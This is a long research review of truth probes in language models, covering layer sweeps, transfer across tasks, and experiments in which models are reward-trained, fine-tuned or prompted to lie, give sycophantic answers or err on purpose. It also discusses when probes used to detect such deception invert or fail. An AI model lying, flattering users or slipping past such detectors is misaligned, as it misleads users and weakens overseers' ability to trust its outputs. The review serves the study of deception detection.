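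Reading several tokens could help for a different reason. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) traced counting through two models and found that information about the count first forms at the counted items in shallow layers. Attention heads in the middle layers then collect it at the position where the model answers. A bare statement doesn't require an answer, so the model may never collect all of that information at the final full stop.

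In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) had six models with 20 to 120 billion parameters count identical items. A linear readout at the last token recovered the count at every depth they tested. Changing the activation along that readout's direction had almost no effect on the answer, but in three of the models, a similar change across the items' positions in the middle layers did affect it. So the information a model uses can be spread over many tokens even when a probe can read the count from one.

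Their readout was most accurate in early layers, the opposite of what Poulis and colleagues found for cities. When the items are identical, the count is almost the same as the length of the sequence, which a model may represent early. But to count the German cities in a list, the model must first identify which ones are German.

### How the layers build and change the direction

Vicidomini examined which parts of a layer produce the truth signal. Each layer's update has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network transforms the information at the current token. Researchers can measure the truth signal in each part separately.

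The study covers 14 models from six families, all with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Most measurements use 250 pairs of bare statements that differ in one content word and end in a full stop, so they concern passive reading. Vicidomini estimated the sampling error of a single AUROC at about 0.022.

At the layer where truth was most readable, attention's contribution had a higher AUROC than the feed-forward network's in all 14 models. The difference exceeded Vicidomini's threshold of 0.03 in 10 of them. This suggests that attention carries the result from the words of the claim to the full stop.

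After that layer, the signal weakens along the single direction that Vicidomini used. To find out why, Vicidomini switched off one of the two components in the next three layers and refitted the direction. The table gives AUROCs for four of the nine models.

| Model | Before the three layers | After them, unchanged | Attention off | Feed-forward off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.691 | 0.551 | 0.531 | 0.744 |
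| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.785 | 0.740 | 0.593 | 0.847 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.831 | 0.793 | 0.738 | 0.846 |
| Phi-2 | 0.694 | 0.655 | 0.630 | 0.711 |

Removing the feed-forward network's contribution improved the readout in all nine models. When Vicidomini removed only the part of that contribution along the truth direction, the AUROC rose by just 0.014 on average, so the network does not mainly work by cancelling the truth signal. In three of six models, removing the rest of the contribution in the layer after the peak made the later readout worse, which suggests that later layers use some of what the network adds.

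The probes of Poulis and colleagues, which can use any direction, still separate simple facts clearly at layer 25 of 32. The decline along one direction therefore does not mean the model has lost the information.

#### Does knowledge make truth one-dimensional?

Vicidomini also compared this single direction, which comes from the main axis of difference within the pairs, with an ordinary linear probe. If the direction does as well as the probe, most of the readable truth signal lies along it. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

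| Statements | Single direction | Linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs of varied, often obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs mixed from two datasets | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Vicidomini concludes that truth takes up more dimensions when a model has learned the facts less well. The evidence is weak, because the gap grows by only 0.011 between common and obscure facts, which is within the sampling error.

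The comparison between models is also inconclusive. Vicidomini estimated each model's knowledge from how many of 200 facts it completed correctly, and reports that the gap shrinks as knowledge increases within each family. This holds for the two Llama-3.2 models, but the higher-scoring Granite model had a slightly larger gap than the other (0.150 against 0.144). The higher-scoring Gemma model also had the larger gap (0.098 against 0.007), although the two Gemma models differ little in knowledge (36% against 34%).

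The increase to 0.203 on mixed material is much larger. It suggests that different kinds of facts have partly different truth directions, although the two datasets also differ in format.

### Comparing task frames at every layer

These results make it unreliable to compare frames at a single layer. If a passive probe works well at one layer but gets a low AUROC on judging prompts at that layer, the two frames might use different truth directions, or the model might reach the same result a few layers later in the judging prompts. Poulis and colleagues found that a question delays the truth signal for some tasks, most strongly for two-city counts. When Tiwari and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B-Instruct answer "True" or "False", probes for its answer were near chance in early layers and levelled off only around layer 20 of 42.

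Both frames therefore need a new probe fitted at every layer. The sweep can begin before the first layer, where every statement in a frame has the same last token, so the AUROC should be exactly 0.5. This checks that the probe can't score above chance from the last token's identity alone. When Vicidomini removed the full stop, the last token belonged to the answer, and the probe could use the word's identity to reach an average AUROC of 0.534 before the first layer.

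The researcher can then apply each passive probe to the judging prompt at every layer, not just the one where it was fitted. If a probe from layer 10 works at layer 16 of the judging prompt, the frames share a direction that appears at different layers, which a same-layer comparison would not show.

The sweep across layers should continue to the last ones, because a probe that works in the middle of a model can fail near the output. In the game that Jayabahu describes, some probes fitted on honest reports rank every claim correctly at earlier layers and invert at later ones when the model has to deceive.

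## Transfer across tasks and kinds of truth

A truth probe can fail on new claims even when the task frame and layer stay the same. The claims may cover a new topic, such as animals instead of cities, or involve a new kind of truth, such as ethics or arithmetic instead of geography. Some researchers conclude that a model has a separate truth direction for each task. Others think that many tasks share one direction, but probes trained on narrow data miss it. The dispute matters for comparing frames, since a probe may fail in a new frame only because the kind of claim also changed.

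### Probes fitted on a model's own answers

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, make the case for separate directions. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer questions from seven datasets:

- Natural Questions and SimpleQA, on general knowledge
- TriviaQA and SQuAD, also on general knowledge, but with a passage to read
- BioASQ, on biology
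- SVAMP, on simple arithmetic
- GSM8K, on harder mathematical word problems

A language model marked each answer against the answer key. The researchers fitted one linear probe per dataset to the last layer's activation at the stop token that ends each answer. All seven probes therefore belong to the producing frame and use on-policy text.

The probes for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA transferred to one another, while those for biology and mathematics mostly worked only on their own material. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes had a similarity above 0.7. The results were similar at layer 21 of 28, at the token before the stop token, and in two other models.

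The word "orthogonal" in the title overstates how different the directions are. Random directions in such a large space have cosines near zero, so a value of 0.3 would indicate a good deal of shared structure. But the transfer failures don't depend on the cosines, and training on more varied data did not remove them. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh. On average it accepted 52% of the correct answers and 34% of the wrong ones. A stricter cutoff reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to 9%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers accepted to 24%.

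One result from Azizian and colleagues fits less well with separate directions. A single probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than the seven specialised probes. They still read this as evidence of orthogonality, because adding the seven specialised probes together worked about as well, and they expected overlapping probes to interfere. But overlapping probes would interfere only if they conflicted.

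### More varied training data

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They first trained a linear probe on TruthfulQA alone, using LLaMA2-7b-chat. The probe was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but only 54% accurate on eight other datasets. Asking the model whether each answer was correct was 63% accurate on those eight.

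They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 tasks and tested on the same eight datasets, which cover three further tasks: short factual questions, summarisation and sentence completion. Accuracy rose to 69% for a fitted probe and 70% for a difference of means, against 65% for asking the model. In Mistral-7b the difference of means reached 77%. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered far more than the number of examples from each. This would make sense if each dataset has its own misleading cues and a probe must be trained on many datasets to avoid relying on them.

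Some of the remaining gap between datasets may also come from such cues. On XSum, a summarisation dataset, the fitted probe was 64% accurate. Adding another summarisation dataset to the training data raised its accuracy only to 66%, but adding XSum itself raised it to 90%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote false answers for many of the datasets, so the probe may have learned to recognise GPT-4 Turbo's false summaries by their style.

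The LessWrong post *how well do truth probes generalise* points to a similar problem. It trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using 18 datasets from three papers. From layer 13 of 40 onwards, 36% of the probes reached more than 80% of the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the test dataset. But the datasets clustered by the paper they came from, and the papers differ in prompt format. The 80% criterion is also lenient. If direct training gives 62% accuracy on yes-or-no questions, random guessing would score 50%, which is already 81% of that.

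### From statements to answers

Bao and colleagues deliberately changed the format by training probes on bare statements about six topics and applying them to question answering in Llama-3.1-8B. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they placed a correct or a wrong option after each question. For TriviaQA, the model wrote 20 answers to each question, so this test used text the model had produced rather than text it had only read.

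The probes transferred to both datasets, and did better when the prompt began with example questions and answers. On MMLU, the results barely changed when three of the five examples were wrong. The probes seem to respond to the final answer, with the examples serving as context. They also had higher AUROCs on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU. This could indicate a general truth direction, but the MMLU probes were trained on only about 4,000 answers from 57 subjects, few enough for a linear probe to overfit.

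Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter the TriviaQA answers, of which 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct, so it accepted about 93% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones. A probe trained on statements the model reads is therefore somewhat useful for filtering answers the model produces, although it still accepts most of the wrong ones.

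The probes also transferred to tests in which the correct answer came from a passage in the prompt. A claim can agree with a passage and still be false. But these passages were ordinary factual texts, so the tests cannot show whether the probes detected agreement with the passage or truth about the world.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues try to reconcile these findings. Under their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, a model has many truth directions. Some work for every kind of claim, some for several kinds and some for only one. A probe learns whatever mixture of these directions separates true from false statements in its training data.

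They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with five kinds of truth:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" |
| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" |
| Logical | "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" |
| Fictional | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information" |

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the claims for the first four kinds, about 1,200 per kind, half of them false. Each of these claims appears as the model's reply to "Please tell me a fact", so the task is framed as producing a claim, although the text is off-policy. For the ethical kind, the user describes an action and the reply says whether it is wrong, which is closer to judging.

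They added two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. The model first answered multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics by itself, then saw each question again with a message from an invented expert who favoured one option. Its new answer counted as a lie if it switched to the expert's option, and as honest if the expert favoured its original answer and it kept that answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so only its earlier answer distinguishes them.

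In expectation-inverted lying, existing true and false statements follow the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user therefore expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues label the false statements honest and the true ones lies.

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four (0.99 from definitional to empirical, for example), but scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. A single probe trained on all the data roughly matched the best specialised probe on each kind.

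Because the labels are reversed for the second kind of lying, a probe that ranked those statements perfectly by literal truth would have an AUROC of 0. The factual probes' AUROC of 0.55 therefore means that they followed neither the literal truth nor the user's expectation. The probe trained on everything has to score true statements higher under an ordinary prompt and false ones higher under the dishonest prompt, so it cannot be a probe for literal truth either. It might detect whether a statement suits the situation, or combine several signals.

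#### What a failed transfer leaves open

Ying and colleagues point out that a probe can fail to transfer either because no shared direction exists or because training did not find it. The second can happen with negated statements. A probe fitted on affirmative statements can label true negated statements false and false ones true, even at a layer where the general truth direction still separates the two.

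A probe transferred from one dataset to another can score close to chance even when the two datasets share a truth direction. Suppose that an activation has two features, x and y. In both datasets, x averages +1 for true claims and −1 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the first dataset, true claims also use slightly more familiar wording, so y averages +0.5 for true claims and −0.5 for false ones. The difference of means is then (2, 1). In the second dataset, y is unrelated to truth and has a standard deviation of 20. A probe that uses the direction (2, 1) therefore scores close to chance on the second dataset, because the variation in y is much larger than the difference in x, although x alone separates true from false claims well in both datasets.

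On the second dataset, the direction (1, 0) has an AUROC of 0.998, but (2, 1) picks up so much irrelevant variation from y that its AUROC is only 0.56. The transfer fails even though x carries the same information about truth in both datasets.

The ordinary cosine is misleading here too. It is 0.89 for these two directions, which suggests that they are nearly interchangeable. Ying and colleagues' weighted cosine, whose full name is Mahalanobis cosine similarity, gives a better answer. In the second dataset the variance of x is 1.25, of which 1 comes from the gap between true and false claims and 0.25 from the spread within each group, and the variance of y is 400. The weighted cosine is therefore

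(1.25 × 2 × 1) / (√(1.25 × 2² + 400 × 1²) · √(1.25 × 1²)) ≈ 0.11

This measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test claims, so it is less surprising that it predicted transfer so well in their data. If one probe ranks the test claims almost perfectly, another will do well to the extent that its scores agree with the first probe's. Researchers can use the measure to explain transfer after the fact, but not to forecast it for a dataset without labels, because they first have to fit a probe on that dataset.

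Azizian and colleagues used the ordinary cosine, which accounted for only about 35% of the variation in how much accuracy their probes lost. Their low cosines are therefore weak evidence that the tasks share no truth signal.

#### What a successful joint probe leaves open

A single probe trained on several subjects can separate true from false in all of them even if the model has no truth feature common to them. Suppose that truth about films moves activations only along x, and truth about mathematics only along y, with the other feature staying near zero in each case. The direction (1, 1) then separates true from false in both subjects.

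Leaving one subject out of the training data is a stronger test. If different subjects had unrelated truth features, a probe trained on films would perform at chance on mathematics. In the held-out tests, Azizian and colleagues' probes did substantially worse than specialised ones, and Liu and colleagues' probes reached about 70% accuracy. Both results are above chance, which suggests that different tasks share part of their truth signal. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on every kind of data they tested it on, so its success shows that one linear detector can work on all of them, but not that it would work on a new kind of lie.

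#### Removing directions

Ying and colleagues' erasure experiments give more direct evidence of partial sharing. In the first, they trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from every activation, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first five probes were all accurate across the datasets, so the model has several general directions at right angles to one another. After removing these directions and others that only some of the datasets share, they could still train probes on a single dataset that worked well on it and were near chance on the rest.

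In the second experiment, Ying and colleagues applied LEACE, which removes linear information about a chosen label, to one kind of truth. They then retrained the probes for the other kinds. Each new probe was still accurate on its own kind, but it was at chance on the removed kind and transferred to only some of the remaining kinds. These results fit directions that partly overlap. Removing a single direction shared by all kinds would have damaged every probe, and removing one of several fully separate directions would have left transfer among the other probes unchanged.

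A direction that works on only one dataset may still have little to do with truth. For instance, one that works only on fictional claims could reflect how Gemini writes false sentences about fiction. To see whether such directions affect a model's answers, Ying and colleagues added them to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as it answered factual questions. They measured the change in

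log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

where the wrong answer is of the same type as the correct one, such as another person's name. Specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions are useful for detecting falsehoods and specific ones for steering the model.

That conclusion needs more evidence. A change of 0.05 alters the ratio of the two probabilities by only about 5%. Most of the specific directions came from factual data, as did the test, while the general direction also reflected sycophancy data. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. A simpler explanation is that a direction steers best on material similar to its training data.

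#### Base and chat models

Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, seems to make Llama models represent sycophantic lying less like other falsehoods. Probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional claims had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter models. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

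Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test this by altering the directions and checking whether the behaviour changed. In two pairs of Qwen models, the probe directions also moved apart, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

### Familiar wording and recall

A probe that transfers well may still be detecting something that correlates with truth, such as familiar wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have") and machine translation into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so the experiment tests whether a probe can still distinguish true statements from false ones, not whether a probe trained on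 the original statements transfers.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements. AUROC fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order made the text less probable to the model. The same happened on three harder datasets. Llama-3.1-70B had the steepest decline of the ten models in the study, which counts against Bao and colleagues' view that more capable models represent truth more consistently. When Haller and colleagues instead asked the models whether statements were true, larger models were slightly more robust to the altered text.

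Haller and colleagues conclude that models tie their knowledge to the surface form of a statement. The translation results weaken this account, because translation hurt the probes badly without making the text less probable. Some typos may also make a name unrecognisable, leaving the model without the information it needs to assess the claim. Negation did not hurt the probes, which Haller and colleagues read as a sign of robustness. But every statement in that version was negated, so a probe could have succeeded through association alone.

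The other candidate is recall, in which the model retrieves something it has learned about the subject, whether or not that information answers the question. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama and Chicago. The association between them leads to a right answer about where Obama studied and a wrong one about where he was born.

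Researchers had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual prompts, then blocked each model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. They trained separate probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers, using the model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before it answers.

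| Model | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.63 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something rather than whether the answer is true. Part of this result follows from how they sorted the errors, because they selected as associated errors those that most resemble correct answers in their dependence on the subject. Other interventions, such as corrupting the activations over the subject's name, support the conclusion because they also affected associated errors and correct answers similarly. However, an AUROC of 0.69 is above chance, so the activations may still carry some information about correctness.

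Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama-3-8B's errors, but about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects. A detector's average over all errors can therefore hide its weakness on the subjects people ask about most.

Recall might also explain the clusters that Azizian and colleagues found. A probe trained on trivia could learn to detect failed recall, which would help with other factual questions but not with mathematics, where many errors are miscalculations. Cheang and colleagues did not test mathematics, so this is only a possibility. Lu's self-judgement direction transferred between mathematics and films, so recall cannot be the only signal that tasks share.

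### Topic, kind of truth and frame

Most of these experiments change several things at once:

| Trained on → tested on | Topic | Kind of truth | Frame | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA → Natural Questions (Azizian) | similar | same | same | good |
| Factual questions → mathematics (Azizian) | new | new | same | poor |
| Statements → TriviaQA answers (Bao) | new | same | reading → producing | partial |
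| Definitional → empirical claims (Ying) | new | new | same | 0.99 |
| Factual claims → sycophantic lies (Ying) | new | new | same, but off-policy → on-policy | about 0.55 |

A probe can fail even when the frame stays the same, and it can still work on a new kind of truth. The table does not show how much a change of frame alone reduces a probe's performance, because Bao and colleagues also changed the topic. Measuring that effect requires keeping the claims the same, as Poulis and colleagues did when they compared passive reading with judging.

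The failure on sycophantic lies is especially hard to explain. The factual claims are full sentences that state their content, while the sycophantic answers have the form "I believe the best answer is (D)" and differ mainly in one letter. The factual probes might do badly on any answer of this form. Testing them on multiple-choice answers when the prompt contains no user opinion would show how much of the failure is due to sycophancy.

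The two main studies also read activations at different depths. Ying and colleagues chose layer 33 of 80 because it gave the best average transfer among their five kinds of truth. Azizian and colleagues read activations at 75% of the model's depth and at the last layer. A probe can transfer at one layer and fail at another, so the choice of layer may explain some of the disagreement.

The most important difference may be the source of the falsehoods. Ying and colleagues used false versions of widely known facts, written by Gemini, and a 70-billion-parameter model would identify most of them as false. The wrong answers in Azizian and colleagues' data are the model's own mistakes, many of which it presumably did not identify as wrong. Lu's results suggest that a probe may follow the model's own classification of a claim. Such a probe could transfer well across the first kind of data and poorly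 across the second, so the representation of truth would look general or task-specific depending on whether the model identifies the false claims as false.

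## Separating the truth from the answer a situation calls for

A truth probe trained on ordinary data may track the answer the situation calls for instead of the truth. These two possibilities predict different probe outputs only when the situation calls for a false answer, for example when the prompt asks the model to lie.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues were early to point out this ambiguity, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. With "Bob" in the prompt, for example, the models learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The labels used to train a probe on the Alice prompts match both the truth and the model's output.

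When Mallen and colleagues applied these probes to the Bob prompts, probes from middle layers usually matched the truth, while probes from later layers sometimes matched the model's output. The truth could still be decoded from the last layer, though. On the hardest quarter of the questions, probes trained on that layer using the Bob prompts and true labels had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for the Alice prompts.

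### A game with allies and rivals

The errors in the Bob prompts coincide with the truth on some questions. In Jayabahu's game, the prescribed answer is always either the truth or its exact opposite. The system prompt states the secret bit, as in "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

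The model replies with a single letter, using a code in the question, such as L for 0 and K for 1. Each trial has a new pair of letters in a random order. Jayabahu records four labels for every trial:

| Label | Meaning | An ally asks | A rival asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The bit the model should report | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | The letter for that bit | K | L |
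| Actual answer | The bit the model reports | depends on the model | depends on the model |

Without the code, the model would answer with the digit itself, so a probe just before the answer could succeed by detecting which digit comes next. With the code, the prescribed letter has almost no correlation with the prescribed bit. However, the truth and the prescribed answer are still the same on every ally trial, so the code does not separate them.

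#### Why the two AUROCs sum to one

Because a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe fitted on ally trials are the same probe, they give every rival trial the same score.

Let s₁ be the score of a random rival trial whose secret bit is 1, and s₀ the score of one whose secret bit is 0. If ties count as half, the AUROC for the truth is

AUROC(truth) = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

On rival trials, a secret bit of 1 means a prescribed answer of 0, so the two groups swap places:

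AUROC(prescribed answer) = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

In any pair of scores, one is higher or the two are equal, so the AUROC for the truth and the AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1. An AUROC of 0.1 for the truth is therefore the same result as 0.9 for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu checked the sum in 751 combinations of model and layer and found it correct to within rounding error, but this only tests the code, since the labels guarantee the sum.

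The proof requires a task with exactly two answers, where the prescribed answer is always wrong on deceptive trials. It does not apply to the Bob prompts, where the prescribed answer is sometimes true.

### What the probes found

The main experiment trained Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning. The model gained 1.5 points for lying to a rival and lost 2 for telling a rival the truth. It gained 1 point for telling an ally the truth and lost 1 for lying to an ally. In the evaluation after training, it lied to rivals on every trial and told allies the truth at least 99.8% of the time.

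Jayabahu then trained probes on the activation just before the answer. At the final layer, probes trained only on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials across three training runs of the model. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials, always with the secret bit as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three runs. The activations were the same in both cases, so the ally-only result does not mean they lacked information about the truth.

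The results depended on layer depth here too. In one run, the ally-only probe worked in earlier layers, but its score fell to 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 and 0.008 at layer 27. The mixed probe had a perfect score from layer 4 onwards.

The mixed probe is not the ally-only probe with its sign reversed. A reversed probe would misrank the ally trials, whereas the mixed probe was fitted to rank both kinds of trial correctly. No linear combination of the prescribed answer and the speaker's role can rank both kinds correctly, for the same reason that association and the presence of "not" are insufficient for negated statements. The two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53 at the final layer, whereas a reversal would give −1. However, Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probes' AUROCs on held-out ally trials, which would have tested this directly.

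The results for other models show that the ally-only probe does not always invert:

| Model | Source of the behaviour | False answers to rivals | Ally-only probe | Mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | instructions | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
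| Llama-3.1-8B, second version | rewards | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | rewards | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models did not learn to lie. They gave every rival the same bit whatever the secret was, and this bit was wrong about half the time. On these models, a probe that followed the prescribed answer would have an AUROC below 0.5, and one that followed the actual answer would be near 0.5. The measured AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 better fit a probe that followed the truth. These models may never have computed the opposite bit, in which case the probe could not have followed the prescribed answer.

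In the models that lie reliably, the prescribed answer and the model's actual answer are nearly always the same, so it is unclear which one the inverted probes follow. Trials where the two differ could settle this, but Jayabahu does not report probe results for them.

A probe's AUROC is also a poor guide to how often a model lies. Jayabahu followed Llama-3.1-8B through three training runs on a version of the game without the letter code. The final-layer AUROC stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying on more than 90% of rival trials. In one run, the AUROC was 0.828 when the lying rate was 95.9% and 0.372 when the rate was 96.4%.

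### Refitted and frozen probes

Training a new probe for each condition can create differences that a single frozen probe does not show. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without changing the model's weights. The mildest instruction was to consider whether revealing the value was wise, and the strictest was to lie on every request.

Jayabahu trained an ally-only probe on one reference wording, froze it, and compared it with new ally-only probes trained on each of the other 14 wordings. On rival trials, the new probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. The gap was largest for the strictest wording, where the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. Both probes classified every held-out ally trial under that wording correctly, so the usual check on held-out ally data would not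 have revealed the new probe's failure on rival trials.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that an activation has one feature for the truth and one for the prescribed answer, each positive for 1 and negative for 0. The truth feature always has a strength of 1. The prescribed-answer feature has a strength of 0.8 under the reference wording and 1.2 under a stricter one. A difference-of-means probe fitted on ally trials points along (1, 0.8) in the first case and (1, 1.2) in the second. Both probes then score trials with the stricter wording:

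| Trial | Activation | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, secret bit 1 | (1, 1.2) | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Ally, secret bit 0 | (−1, −1.2) | −1.96 | −2.44 |
| Rival, secret bit 1 | (1, −1.2) | 0.04 | −0.44 |
| Rival, secret bit 0 | (−1, 1.2) | −0.04 | 0.44 |

The frozen probe ranks the rival trials correctly and the refitted probe ranks them in reverse, although the truth feature is equally strong under both wordings. A researcher who looked only at refitted probes might conclude that the stricter wording had inverted the model's representation of truth.

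The activations changed even though the frozen probe remained stable. From layer 16 onwards, changing the wording moved the activations more on rival trials than on ally trials.

A frozen probe is not always the better measure either. Jayabahu also took a mixed probe from the original game and applied it, without retraining it, to a version in which the model has to work out the secret bit. In the reward-trained Gemma model, this frozen probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while new probes trained on that version reached 1.000. Freezing a probe tests whether one direction keeps its meaning, while refitting it tests whether any direction carries the information. Jayabahu recommends reporting both results.

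### Limits of the game

The most important limitation is that the system prompt states the secret bit, so the mixed probe may be detecting a retained copy of the prompt. This is much easier than detecting whether a claim about the world is true.

The version with an inferred bit addresses part of this concern. In one example, the prompt states that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. In Gemma-2-9B with instructions to deceive, the mixed probe performed at chance through layer 16 and perfectly by layer 24. Separate probes could detect which queue was longer and the direction of the rule by layer 8, so the mixed probe was not just adding up those two facts. It seems to have read a result that the model computed in later layers.

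However, this model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and answered allies correctly only 73.3% of the time. Its ally-only probe scored between 0.374 and 0.551 across the layers tested, far from the near-zero scores in the original game. In three attempts, training with rewards failed to produce a model that deceived rivals about an inferred bit. The strongest inversions therefore come only from bits stated outright in the prompt.

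The mixed probes also had more training data than the ally-only probes (700 examples versus about 350), and Jayabahu did not compare them at equal size. The perfect score shows that the bit is recoverable, but not how much of the improvement comes from making the two labels differ rather than from the extra data. The method also needs rival trials with known answers, which may not exist for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

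Finally, recovering the bit does not show that the model believes it or uses it. When Jayabahu added the mixed direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model, at up to 1.35 times their median length, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful. In the instructed Gemma model at layer 32, on rival trials with a secret bit of 1, the ally-only direction moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93%, while the mixed direction moved it only between 37% and 52%. The mixed direction thus had less influence on the answer, even though it read the truth better. Even the larger effect does not show that the model uses a representation of truth, because shifting the activations the same way on every trial could simply favour answering 1.

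### Judging statements under deceptive instructions

In the game, the model reports a fact from its prompt. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) instead ask the model to judge whether statements are true using its own knowledge. Their prompts describe the model as an honest assistant, simply an assistant, or a dishonest assistant that "must always be deceptive". The model answers "True" or "False", correctly under the first two prompts and incorrectly under the deceptive one.

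Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged 97% of affirmative statements correctly under the truthful prompt and 10% under the deceptive one. On negated statements, the figures were 93% and 32%. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct also mostly followed the instructions on affirmative statements, judging 98% correctly under the truthful prompt and 16% under the deceptive one.

Long and colleagues trained separate probes for each prompt to predict the instructed output from the activation just before the answer. At layer 16 of Llama, probes that account for polarity were 83% accurate under the truthful prompt, 86% under the neutral one and 79% under the deceptive one. Accuracy on simple statements peaked around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma.

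These accuracies cannot show whether the probes decode the truth or the output. Under the deceptive prompt, the instructed output is "True" exactly when the statement is false, so reversing the sign of a probe for one gives a probe for the other with the same accuracy. Long and colleagues suggest that the factual signal survives and that later layers change which word the model chooses. They base this partly on the claim that a single boundary predicts the instructed output under all three prompts, but they fitted a different probe for each prompt. Applying the truthful-prompt probe unchanged to the deceptive prompt would show whether it still separates true from false statements in the same way or reverses them.

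Tiwari and colleagues provide better evidence. Using the released code, they fitted a probe to the truth of each statement at layer 20 of Gemma. Under the deceptive prompt, its AUROC was 0.98, although only about 40% of the model's answers were correct. A probe that used only the word the model was about to output could match the truth at most about 60% of the time, even with its sign reversed. This probe must therefore use more than that word, but it could still be using how strongly the model favours "True", since a model can answer "True" to nearly every statement and still favour it more strongly for false ones.

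Their interventions leave a similar doubt. Removing the whole truth direction changed 18% of the model's answers. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the output changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features clearly affect the output, but such a one-sided change could come from either a weaker tendency to answer "True" or a loss of information about truth.

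#### Which layers shifted

Long and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to break activations down into features, then compared the averages between prompts. The truthful and neutral averages were nearly the same throughout Llama, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The deceptive average moved away from the truthful one mainly in layers 10 to 16 of Llama and layers 16 to 32 of Gemma.

This does not show that the representation of truth flipped in those layers, because the averages combine true and false statements. If half the statements are true, and the activations for true and false statements swapped, the average would not change. The average could instead have shifted because of something common to every deceptive prompt, such as the word "dishonest", which would move all the scores together and leave the AUROC unchanged.

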